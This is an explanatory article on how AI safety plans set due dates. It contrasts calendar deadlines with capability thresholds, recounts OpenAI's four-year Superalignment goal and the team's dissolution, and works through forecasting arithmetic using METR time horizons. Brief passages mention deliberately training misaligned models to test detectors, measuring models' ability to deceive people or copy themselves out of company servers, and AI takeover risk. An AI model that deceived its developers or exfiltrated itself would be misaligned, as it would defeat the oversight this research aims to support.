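# Calendar deadlines and capability-based milestones in AI safety plans

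## Two ways to say when safety work must be finished

AI safety is research and engineering to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. It covers alignment (trying to make a system reliably pursue what its developers intend), safeguards that stop users from getting dangerous help, and ordinary security against theft. People who plan this work have two ways to say when it must be finished. A *calendar deadline* is a goal due on a stated date, regardless of what AI systems can do by then. A *capability-based milestone* is a goal due before or when AI systems reach a stated level of ability, whenever that happens.

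Leading AI companies have used both calendar deadlines and capability-based milestones. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a four-year deadline for solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Two months later, Anthropic published a policy that tied safeguards to what its models could do. The company has since added a public roadmap of goals, many with dates (Anthropic, 2026).

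### Why the work has a due time

Developers can fix most software faults after release, but some of the harms that concern AI safety researchers can't be repaired afterwards. The clearest example is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the model and, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), may also be able to undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer publishes them. Stolen weights can't be recalled either, so protection against theft has to be working before the model worth stealing exists.

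Alignment research must be finished by a certain point for a different reason. OpenAI's alignment methods in 2023 relied on people judging whether a model's answers were good, and OpenAI expected this to stop working once models became much smarter than the people judging them. A replacement has to be ready by then because without one, a developer can't tell whether training has gone wrong.

Planners don't know when dangerous AI systems will arrive, so they can't count back from that date to decide when to start safety work. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow or level off, continue at its recent rate, or speed up dramatically because AI had begun to accelerate AI research. A safety plan has to work in any of these cases.

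### Forecasts and lead times

Forecasters often put the question in terms of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. An *AGI timeline* is a forecast of when AI will match people at most intellectual work. It is useful to give a probability for each year, because a single year doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast a narrower ability: when AI would write code so well that a leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human programmers than give up AI for coding. In August 2026, he put the chance of this at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. His median was therefore before 2030, but he left a 20% chance that it would take more than eight years. The forecast assumed that AI would advance as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it.

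A planner who wants a date has to decide which forecasters to believe, and they disagree widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), most of the experts on a panel expected AGI before 2100, and their median forecast was 2050. Five months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The two questions differ, since the panel counted AGI as existing once more than half of its own members agreed that it did. The later forecasters also had newer evidence, above all an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was now making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Still, different definitions and a few months of news don't seem enough to fully explain a gap of more than twenty years.

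A planner also needs to know the *lead time*, which is how long a safeguard or research result takes to produce once work on it starts. A company can rewrite a usage rule in an afternoon, but some security measures take years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI companies can protect themselves against the most capable state attackers, meaning an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of up to a billion dollars and skills well ahead of anything public. To withstand such an attack, a company needs buildings that follow the American standard for rooms holding secret intelligence, a network with no connection to the outside, and staff who have passed deep vetting. It also needs AI chips with security features that take years to develop, so it must approach the chip makers while they are still settling the design.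 According to the SL5 standard, such measures "cannot be retrofitted on short notice".

### Thresholds and if-then commitments

A capability-based milestone instead depends on a *capability threshold*, the stated level of ability that triggers a requirement. The Carnegie Endowment paper gives an example for chemical and biological weapons. The example involves a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. A model reaches the threshold when its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. This definition is specific enough to debate, although nobody could run the experiment that would directly test whether a model has reached the threshold.

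Developers usually attach a threshold to an *if-then commitment*, a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place". In the weapons example, Y means that determined users reliably fail to get the dangerous advice out of the model and that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain its weights. The Carnegie Endowment version also specifies what a company does if the safeguards are not ready, which is to delay releasing the model or developing it further.

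People with very different AGI timelines can accept the same if-then commitment. Someone who expects the dangerous ability next year will think the commitment urgent, while someone who expects it in 2060 will think it easy to keep, since for decades it would require little more than testing.

### One goal written both ways

The goal of protecting model weights against state-backed thieves could be written as a calendar deadline: "We will protect our model weights against state-backed thieves by 1 July 2027." It could also be written as a capability-based milestone: "We will protect our model weights against state-backed thieves before any of our models can automate AI research."

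Real plans use wording similar to both. Anthropic has set 1 July 2027 as its target for broadly hardening its systems against attempts to compromise its weights and its training. In the same document, it calls it plausible that its AI could fully automate the work of large, first-rate research teams as soon as early 2027. Thiergart and colleagues see protecting a laboratory that is approaching fully automated AI research as a main use of the strictest protection. They pick that moment because a model that can do AI research could help whoever holds it build even better models, which makes it an obvious target for a rival state.

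A calendar deadline, such as July 2027, sets when the work must be finished but leaves open what models will be able to do by then. A security chief can hire staff and sign a building contract to meet that date, and she can tell her board whether the project is on schedule. But she can't tell the board whether the date is soon enough, because the company's models may have been doing AI research for half a year by then, or they may be nowhere near able to do it.

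If the company keeps to the capability version, the safeguard will be in place before the danger arrives, however fast or slowly AI advances. But this version sets no date, so the security chief can't tell whether to budget for the building contract this year or in 2029. Somebody also has to judge when a model "can automate AI research", and reasonable engineers could disagree about that for months.

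Neither version defines "protect". A goal needs a test of completion as well as a due time, and the two are separate choices. Anthropic's *Previous goals* sets both for a system to find ways around the company's safeguards against weapons advice. The target date was 1 January 2027, and the test was whether the system's findings matched or exceeded those of all the outsiders the company paid to look for such weaknesses.

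### When progress is faster or slower than expected

Suppose the company starts work on 1 January 2026, the work takes eighteen months, and its forecasters expect a model able to automate AI research at the end of 2027. If the forecast is right, a deadline of 1 July 2027 leaves six months to spare. The table shows what happens under each wording if the model arrives earlier or later than forecast. The dates are invented for illustration.

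| | Faster: the model arrives in January 2027 | Slower: the model arrives in January 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar deadline of 1 July 2027 | The team finishes on schedule, six months after the danger began | The team finishes on schedule, two and a half years before the danger begins |
| Capability-based milestone | The goal falls due with a third of the work undone, and the company must hold the model back or break its word | The goal falls due in 2030, so the team has time to spare and a standing temptation to postpone |

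In the faster case, the same amount of work is unfinished in January 2027 under both wordings, because writing the goal in terms of capability doesn't speed up the work. Under the calendar deadline, the company is still on track by its own measure, and a thief has six months in which to succeed once. Under the capability-based milestone, the shortfall is plain on the day the model reaches the threshold, and the company, if it does what it promised, bears the loss of keeping a valuable model out of use.

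In the slower case, finishing early has drawbacks too. Very strict security slows researchers down enough that Anthropic has been building prototype environments largely to measure the lost productivity. Protection designed in 2026 may also suit the chips and attacks of 2026 better than those of 2030. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem for governments as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for proof can leave society exposed. A capability-based milestone lets the company avoid the drawbacks of finishing early, but it also lets managers truthfully say, year after year, that the work isn't due yet.

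How much that delay matters depends on the lead time. Let *T* be the day a model first reaches the threshold, *S* the day the team starts work on the safeguard, and *L* the lead time. The safeguard is ready in time only if *S* + *L* ≤ *T*. A team with a calendar deadline *D* plans its work so that *S* + *L* ≤ *D*. Its remaining risk is that the threshold comes before the deadline, and it can use a timeline for the threshold to estimate the probability that *T* < *D*. On Halstead's August figures, for instance, a safeguard needed before AI takes over coding and due in January 2030 would have had a 60% chance of coming too late.

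A team with a capability-based milestone has to start by *T* − *L*, where *T* is when AI reaches the threshold and *L* is how long the work takes, but it doesn't know *T*. It can wait for a warning sign, such as a jump in test scores, if the sign appears at least *L* before the threshold. A team that can build a filter in six weeks may well be able to wait, but one that needs a shielded building and a new generation of chips can't unless the sign comes years ahead. Uncertainty about when AI will arrive therefore affects the choice of due date under a calendar deadline and the choice of start date under a capability-based milestone.

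AI companies can ease the problem by doing some of the work before the warning comes, so that less remains to be done afterward. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to begin the slow parts now, so that by 2028 or 2029 a company could put the strictest protection in place within six months of deciding to.

Recent forecasting errors have mostly been underestimates of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events), AI experts and the general public had all expected less than happened. Leaders of AI companies had mostly been a little too optimistic. These results are a reason to give the "faster" column more attention for now, but they are weaker evidence about the next eighteen months,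 because forecasters who know they have underestimated progress will adjust and may overshoot.

### Three views and where they part

Some people want plans to set deadlines by date. They can accept that a date will probably be wrong, because having one gets work started and lets outsiders see whether the work is late. Others prefer capability levels, because they think the danger depends on what a model can do, not on the date. A third view combines the two, for example by using a capability threshold to define what must be true before a model goes into use, and dates to make sure the slow parts of the work begin early enough.

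Much of the disagreement is about how far anyone can trust AI forecasts. If forecasters could predict when an ability will arrive to within a year or so, a date with a modest margin would work nearly as well as a capability threshold. When experts' median forecasts lie decades apart, planners have much less to go on. With capability thresholds, testers may be unable to tell whether a model has reached one, which leaves people arguing about whether the safety work is due at all. Under any plan, the developer also has to decide what to do if the work isn't finished when it is due. It can move the date, redefine the threshold, hold back the model or go ahead without the safeguard.

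## The case for a date, and OpenAI's four-year goal

OpenAI announced its four-year goal on 5 July 2023 and gave it to a new team called Superalignment. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. Leike explained the deadline at length in two podcast interviews that summer, and his explanation is a good statement of the case for working to a date.

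### The goal and the resources behind it

OpenAI thought superintelligence seemed far off but "could arrive this decade". It didn't know how fast AI would develop over the next few years, so it aimed the work at superintelligence rather than AGI to be ready for the harder case.

The team planned to build an *automated alignment researcher*, an AI system that can do most of the work of a human alignment researcher, and then run it on a huge scale to work out how to align more capable systems. People would first have to make sure they could trust it. The team needed a way to train the system on tasks that people find hard to judge, for example by having other AI models point out its mistakes. It also needed ways to check the result, such as automated searches for bad behavior and for signs of trouble inside the model. To test these checks, it would deliberately train some misaligned models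 and see whether the checks caught them.

OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, for use over the four years. In Filan's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike said the secured total included everything the company could already use and everything it had on order. He thought the 20% might exceed all other investment in alignment combined. He said that if the share had been much larger, people could have asked whether OpenAI was still able to train leading models.

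According to a footnote in the announcement, the problem would count as solved only if the team provided evidence and arguments that convinced researchers in machine learning and AI safety. This test is demanding but vague. Leike said experts disagreed a great deal about how hard alignment was and which research looked promising. Much of the field might therefore have remained unconvinced in July 2027, whatever the team had produced.

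### Why four years

Leike told Filan that he wanted a very ambitious goal that felt achievable and would still be useful if AI progress turned out to be very fast. When a listener to another podcast asked whether he expected AGI in roughly four years, Leike didn't offer a forecast. He told the host, Wiblin, that nobody really knew how much time was left, and that four years was a middle ground between this uncertainty and a deadline the team could plausibly meet. On Twitter, he added that he would rather solve alignment too soon than too late.

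Finishing late would be much worse than finishing early. If OpenAI's team finished in 2027 and superintelligence came in 2040, the company would have spent money and computing power sooner than it needed to. But if the team planned for 2035 and superintelligence came in 2028, nobody would know how to control it. A planner should therefore pick a date well before superintelligence is most likely to arrive. Finishing early also does less harm in alignment research than in security. Researchers can keep a finished alignment method until it is needed without slowing anyone down, although they might have to rework it for later models.

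Leike had less evidence for judging what the team could achieve. A builder knows roughly how long a secure data center takes because other people have built one, but nobody had ever aligned a superintelligence. The four years were therefore the time the team allowed itself rather than an estimate of how long the work would take.

### The schedule, counted back from mid-2027

When Filan asked where the team should be after two years, Leike worked backward from the deadline.

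| By | What the team should have |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | A set of techniques it would trust to align the automated researcher, with mostly engineering left to do |
| Mid-2026 | The automated researcher, mostly finished |
| Mid-2027 | A solution to the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, found with the automated researcher's help |

The team therefore had about two years for the open research questions. The last and hardest step had only one year, but Leike expected to get far more work done in that year than in the others. If AI does 99% of the tasks in a research project, the same number of people can get through up to a hundred times as much, because they do only the remaining 1%. At 99.9%, they can get through up to a thousand times as much. This is also why he planned for a small team. It had about 20 people in July 2023, and he thought it unlikely to pass 100 within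 the four years.

Leike said the automated researcher would be mostly finished after three years, "assuming the capabilities are there", a condition he mentioned only in passing. His team could work on aligning such a system, but it relied on others to build a model capable of doing the research. No such model existed in 2023. The team had tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on alignment research and found it not very useful. Leike said that if better models came late, the project might take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent. If AI advanced faster than expected, the team might have less than four years and would have to adapt its plan.

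The plan was therefore partly capability-based. Let *R* be the day a model first becomes good enough to do alignment research, and suppose the team needs about a year from then to solve the rest. The team finishes in mid-2027 or a year after *R*, whichever is later, which is in time only if it comes before *T*, the day superintelligence arrives. Slow progress in AI delays both *R* and *T*, which is why Leike could be relaxed about it. But no deadline helps if *R* and *T* are less than about a year apart. For example, if a company has a model good enough for alignment research in January 2029 and superintelligence arrives that June, the team finishes in January 2030, seven months too late, even though AI has advanced more slowly than the team's schedule assumed.

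Leike thought it reasonably likely that AI would improve very suddenly at some point, so the size of this gap mattered to his plan. He had some reason to hope it would be wide enough. Large training runs usually take a few months, so a model that could help design its successor could work on alignment before that successor was ready. Automated researchers might also do the equivalent of thousands of years of work every week. These claims are about what AI will be able to do at a certain stage, and whether they are true doesn't depend on the date a company chooses.

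### What a date does for a plan

Companies hire, buy and budget by the calendar. OpenAI, for example, reassessed its allocation of computing power every quarter, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024). A research manager who wants a share of next quarter's chips has to explain what her team will do with them and by when, which is easier if her goal has a date.

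A date also gets work started before there is any warning sign. It can serve as a *forcing function*, an arrangement that makes an organization do work it would otherwise put off. Leike told Wiblin that the team would work on alignment problems "that we don't really have yet". In 2023, people could still judge most of what ChatGPT produced, so a team that waited for a model whose output they couldn't judge would have had nothing to do. Nobody knew how long the research would take, so the safest course was to start at once.

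A deadline such as July 2027 is also easy to check. It requires no testing, and a company can't postpone it by disputing how capable its models are. Leike accepted that OpenAI would have to tell the public if it missed the goal. The earlier dates in his schedule would also have been useful. If the team had no convincing techniques in mid-2025, its managers would have known two years ahead that the goal was at risk.

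Finally, counting back from a date makes planners state their assumptions. Leike stated his condition about capabilities when Filan asked him for a two-year target. It doesn't appear in OpenAI's announcement.

### The objections in 2023

Many people doubted that the team could succeed within four years. A play-money prediction market put the chance at 15%. Leike put the chance that some version of the plan would eventually succeed at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier, but he pointed out that success within four years could be a much harder question. Someone could consistently accept both estimates by thinking that the approach was sound but the date was probably wrong. Such a date may be acceptable as a target meant to stretch a team, but anyone who took it as a forecast would have been misled.

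Other critics objected to OpenAI's method. Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, described it on Twitter as a plan to build AGI in four years and then tell it to solve alignment. Filan put a more detailed objection to Leike, arguing that an AI system that does original alignment research has to be clever, creative, able to plan, and very good at thinking about how AI goes wrong. That combination might itself be dangerous, and a team that had made such a system safe might have few problems left for the system to solve. Leike replied that only experiments could show the order in which these skills would appear. Researchers could measure how good a model was at deceiving people or copying itself out of the company's computers, and compare this with how much it helped their work. He also believed that evaluating alignment research is easier than doing it, so people could check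 what the system produced.

This dispute affects the schedule as well as the method. If the critics were right, most of the difficulty fell before mid-2026, while people would still be doing most of the research themselves. The large speed-up Leike expected in the final year would then have come too late to help with the hardest part.

Another objection was that the deadline applied only to the safety work. OpenAI did not promise to stop building more capable models if July 2027 came without a solution. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller asked for that promise, and Liron Shapira, a technology entrepreneur, argued in The Information that OpenAI should pause instead. Their point is strong because OpenAI was among the few organizations with some control over when superintelligence would arrive.

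The compute pledge also drew doubts because it was a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company was going to acquire much more. If its computing power doubled every year, for instance, the promised amount would equal only 2.5% of the total by July 2026. Leike told Wiblin that the pledge should be compared with earlier investment in alignment, which it exceeded by much more than a factor of three.

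### How the team ended

The team lasted ten months. In May 2024, Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI, and Leike resigned two days later. The company then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

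Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Five of these people said the problem grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. The team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

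One source said that nobody ever told the team whether the compute pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team 1% in the first year and still claimed to be on schedule.

### The company's priorities and the deadline

An article in Lawfare concluded that OpenAI was apparently no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was more open to the change because OpenAI had moved the researchers into its main research arm, but he granted that critics had good reason to be skeptical. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by describing a different approach to safety, which put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work to make future ones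 safe. That approach ties the pace of safety work to the development of new models, so it gives up the main advantage of Leike's deadline, which was to start on a problem years before any model posed it.

The refused requests are good evidence of how OpenAI's leaders ranked this research against other uses of the same chips, but weak evidence against setting dates. A team with a capability-based milestone would have faced the same leaders, who could also have said that no model was near the threshold. OpenAI later also broke up a team with a more open-ended purpose, promoting the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team's seven members moved to other teams.

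OpenAI disbanded the team more than a year before the first target in Leike's schedule, so nobody found out whether it would have kept to the plan. The team's end therefore doesn't show that four years was too short.

The deadline did little to protect the team's budget. OpenAI had set a date for the result but not for providing the compute, which it continued to allocate every quarter. With the deadline years away, its leaders could refuse a request in any quarter and tell themselves there was time to make up for it. If OpenAI had promised the team a stated share of its compute by the end of 2023, a shortfall would have been a clear breach within six months. Even the vague pledge had some value, because Kahn's sources could compare the number in it with what the team received.

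OpenAI kept doing alignment research after the team was gone, and it has since announced other target dates. It also gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute. In June 2026, about when Leike had wanted the automated researcher mostly finished, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, gave an interview on the state of the field. In Reed's summary, Irving thought AI companies' alignment plans might work, but he saw no compelling evidence that they would keep working as AI went from human level to superintelligence. He expected superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. If he is right, a solution in July 2027 would have come only a year or two before superintelligence might arrive.

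## How a planning horizon is derived from a forecast of AGI

Leike chose four years as a compromise between his uncertainty about AI progress and what his team could plausibly achieve. A planner can instead start from a forecast and work out a *planning horizon*, the number of years allotted to a plan, and the risk that comes with it. The arithmetic is short, but it is harder to decide which ability to forecast, how likely that ability is in each year, and how bad it would be to finish late.

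### From a probability to a date

The planner first picks the AI capability that makes the safety work necessary, which often isn't AGI. For example, protection against theft has to work once a model is worth stealing, while a way to supervise AI smarter than people can come later.

The easiest ability to check may not be the most useful one to forecast. A forecaster who chose "AI that can do 99% of remote jobs" could spend weeks on the last 1%, such as jobs that the law reserves for people, and would still have to guess how that milestone relates to the danger. In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord instead forecast the arrival of AI that could take over the world and would at least double the pace of scientific progress. He accepts this vaguer target because he regards its arrival as the deadline for alignment.

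Next, the planner needs the probability that the ability will have arrived by each year. Suppose, as an invented example, that her forecasters give it a 10% chance of arriving within two years, 25% within four and 50% within eight. She then decides what chance of being late she will accept. If she accepts 25%, her deadline is the end of year 4. Finally, she subtracts the time the work takes from the deadline. Work that takes three years has to start within the next year, and work that takes five years can't meet the deadline even if it starts today.

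Now suppose a new model surprises the forecasters, and they raise their estimates to 25% within two years and 50% within four.

| | First forecast | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival within two years | 10% | 25% |
| Chance of arrival within four years | 25% | 50% |
| Chance that a four-year plan is late | 25% | 50% |
| Deadline if the planner accepts a one-in-four chance of being late | Year 4 | Year 2 |
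| Latest start for work that takes three years | A year from now | A year ago |

The four-year plan now has a 50% chance of finishing too late, although the work itself hasn't changed. The three-year project now exceeds the planner's risk tolerance. If the project starts today, the chance that the ability arrives before it is finished is between 25% and 50%, or about 37% if the risk is spread evenly over years 3 and 4. She can accept that risk, add staff, or reduce the project to what a team can finish in two years. A company that builds leading models can also slow its own progress toward the ability, which an outside research group can't do.

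Deadlines also move as time passes without the ability arriving. The first forecast gives a 10% chance that it arrives in the first two years. If it doesn't, the chance that it arrives by the end of year 4 falls from 25% to about 17%, because years 3 and 4 hold 15 of the remaining 90 percentage points. With the same tolerance, the planner could now set her deadline a little after the end of year 5. She should therefore redo the calculation periodically, even if her forecasters never change their minds.

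### Why the median is usually the wrong date

Forecasters often sum up their views with a median, the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Ord's median is 2038, so by his estimate a research program due that year would have an even chance of finishing after it was needed. He also told Wiblin that he couldn't rule out AGI arriving in the next nine months.

The right tolerance depends on what it costs to be wrong in each direction. Let *F* be the chance that the ability arrives before the deadline, *a* the cost of each year by which the work is finished too early, and *b* the cost of each year by which it is finished too late. Moving the deadline back by a year saves *a* if the ability comes later than the deadline, which has probability 1 − *F*, and costs *b* if it comes sooner, which has probability *F*. The planner should stop moving the deadline when the two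 balance:

*a*(1 − *F*) = *bF*, so *F* = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If finishing a year late is as bad as finishing a year early, *F* is 50% and the deadline should be the median, which is year 8 on the first forecast. If a year late is three times as bad, *F* is 25% and the deadline is year 4. If it is nine times as bad, *F* is 10% and the deadline is year 2. Someone who plans on the median assumes the two mistakes are equally bad, which few people who work on catastrophic risks believe.

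The formula applies when the damage grows steadily with each year of delay. When a model's weights are stolen, most of the harm is done on the day the thief gets them, so the planner should instead compare the drawbacks of hurrying with how fast the chance of AGI's arrival is rising. A rise of 2 percentage points in a year may not justify much haste, but a rise of 15 probably does.

The median is also a poor cutoff for long projects, because AGI may arrive after it. Some people drop a project that would produce results in 2030 because their median is 2029. On the first forecast above, an eight-year project has a 50% chance of finishing in time, and a two-year project has a 90% chance. The longer project therefore has the higher expected value if its results would be worth more than 1.8 times as much.

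### Turning a measured trend into a date

The probabilities above are invented. A planner can base hers on evidence by measuring how fast AI is improving and extending the trend. Many people do this with METR's *time horizon*, which measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed to get each task's length. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to show how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, though the agent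 is typically several times faster.

If the length of tasks AI can do doubles at a steady pace, the number of doublings needed to reach a target length is the base-2 logarithm of the target length divided by the current length. Suppose a safeguard has to be ready before AI can do tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours, and the best model can do two-hour tasks, roughly the length METR measured for OpenAI's GPT-5. The target is 83.5 times as long, which takes 6.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, the safeguard is due in 45 months. At four months per doubling, it is due in 26.

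Those figures are illustrative, and METR has since published newer ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at about six and a half months over the whole record, but a little over four months since 2023. METR updated its measurements again on 20 November 2026. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reported that the best models could by then complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length was doubling every 3.6 months. The table below compares the original example with two that start from a 40-hour week.

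| Current length | Target length | Doublings | At seven months each | At four months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 167 hours (a working month) | 6.4 | 45 months | 26 months |
| 40 hours | 167 hours | 2.1 | 14 months | 8 months |
| 40 hours | 2,000 hours (a working year) | 5.6 | 40 months | 23 months |

At the latest pace METR reports, the waits are about a tenth shorter than in the last column, and models would reach month-long tasks around July 2027. The choice of target matters at least as much as the pace. METR can't settle whether the danger begins with month-long or year-long tasks, because that depends on what someone could do with a model capable of them.

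A trend gives a single date, but the planner needs probabilities, which she can get by deciding how likely each combination of pace and target is. If she thinks the four combinations that start from 40 hours are equally likely, there is a 25% chance that the ability arrives within 8 months, 50% within 14 and 75% within 23. With a tolerance of one in four, her deadline is about eight months away. She should also set aside some probability for the trend breaking in either direction, since this calculation assumes that one of the four combinations is right.

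#### How much the trend can bear

Errors in measuring today's models have little effect on the forecast date. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, including for tasks that no person had completed. Some plausible errors changed the time horizons by a factor of up to 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

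A change of pace causes more error, because its effect grows with the distance to the target. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) made up a large share of spending on computing power. By November 2026, METR had seen no sign of one. The forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* shows how quickly the effect grows. It started from the 2019–2025 trend and put the best time horizon at the end of 2026 at 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. A working week is right at the upper end of that range. The comparison is rough because METR has since changed its tasks.

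Very long tasks are also hard to measure. In May 2026, METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) used an updated set with longer tasks, but the human times for these were mostly estimates. Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the human time. This is reassuring for extrapolations from 40 hours, as long as the pattern holds for tasks longer than those in the data.

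More seriously, METR's tasks may not resemble the work a planner cares about. They come with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. According to Faisal's summary, when AI had to succeed 80% of the time instead of the usual 50%, it could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the METR-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long.

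A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If AI improved at real work as fast as it does at METR's tasks, it would handle real work of any given length about 18 months after it handled METR tasks of that length. But Naam found that the gap was widening, so a planner who adds 18 months could still set a date that is too early. The right measure depends on the danger. In a cyberattack, the break-in either works or it doesn't, so METR's tasks may be a fair guide. Automating AI research also takes judgment about which ideas are worth pursuing, and METR has too few tasks that test this judgment to show a trend that could be extended to a date.

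### How much extra weight early arrival deserves

Even with a good forecast of AGI, planners have to choose which part of it to plan for. Many people in AI safety give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify, because they expect an hour of their work to do more good if AGI comes soon.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gave an early version of the argument. If AI comes in forty years, many other people will have time to work on safety, but if it comes in five, only people working now can help. Extra work also tends to achieve less as the total grows. Cotton-Barratt reasoned that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the effort, so going from 10 to 20 researcher-years helps about as much as going from 100 to 200. An extra researcher-year is therefore worth ten times as much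 on a problem that will receive a tenth of the total effort.

He turned this into a formula that compares AI arriving within twenty years ("soon") with AI arriving in the five decades after that ("later"). The value of extra work on the first case relative to the second is the product of three ratios, for which he collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median estimates were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that work done now would be 1.5 times as well aimed at the near case, and that the later case would receive ten times as much work in total:

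0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

So an extra hour spent on the near case was worth about three times as much, even though that case was much less likely.

The formula leaves out growth. A year earlier, Ord had argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that an hour spent recruiting people to the cause could produce a hundred hours of work later. Research on a specific problem might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, because researchers might choose the wrong problem or tools that make the work easy might not exist yet. He therefore favored recruiting, training and setting priorities first, and doing most of the specific research later. He made an exception for work in which each result depends on the one before and extra staff can't make up for a late start.

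Cotton-Barratt's second model accounts for growth by assuming that work attracts more work, so a 1% boost today remains a 1% boost until AI arrives. The value of new work then depends on how much people have already done, because a 1% boost takes less work in a smaller field. The median estimate was that the later case had received three times as much work so far. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later case about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the near one. He designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

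Even if the first model is right, its result of 3.3 is shaky. Multiplying the lowest estimates Ord received gives about 0.1, and multiplying the highest gives about 150. The probabilities have also changed a great deal since 2014, when Ord cited a survey whose median estimate for roughly human-level AI was 2040. If AI were now as likely to come soon as later and the other estimates stayed the same, the near case would come out ahead in both models, by a factor of 15 in the first and 3 in the second.

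#### Forethought's reply

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, accepts much of this argument but disputes the conclusion. It compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each, it estimates *leverage*, or how much good a given effort would do if automation came then.

Forethought, a research organization, agrees that short timelines are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI takeover. But later dates give people time to build up money, staff and understanding. The effective altruism community, which has funded much of the work on AI risk, has grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued for the eight years between the first two dates, the community would become two to six times as large.

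The note also makes a less familiar argument about how much people would gain by preventing a takeover. Forethought estimates that the future after a successful transition would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research were automated in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes it more likely that a handful of people seize power. It also estimates that the 2035 future would be 55–90% more valuable than the 2045 one, largely because it expects authoritarian countries to have more influence by 2045. If the 2035 future is 50% more valuable than the 2027 one, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would need to cut it by more than 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good.

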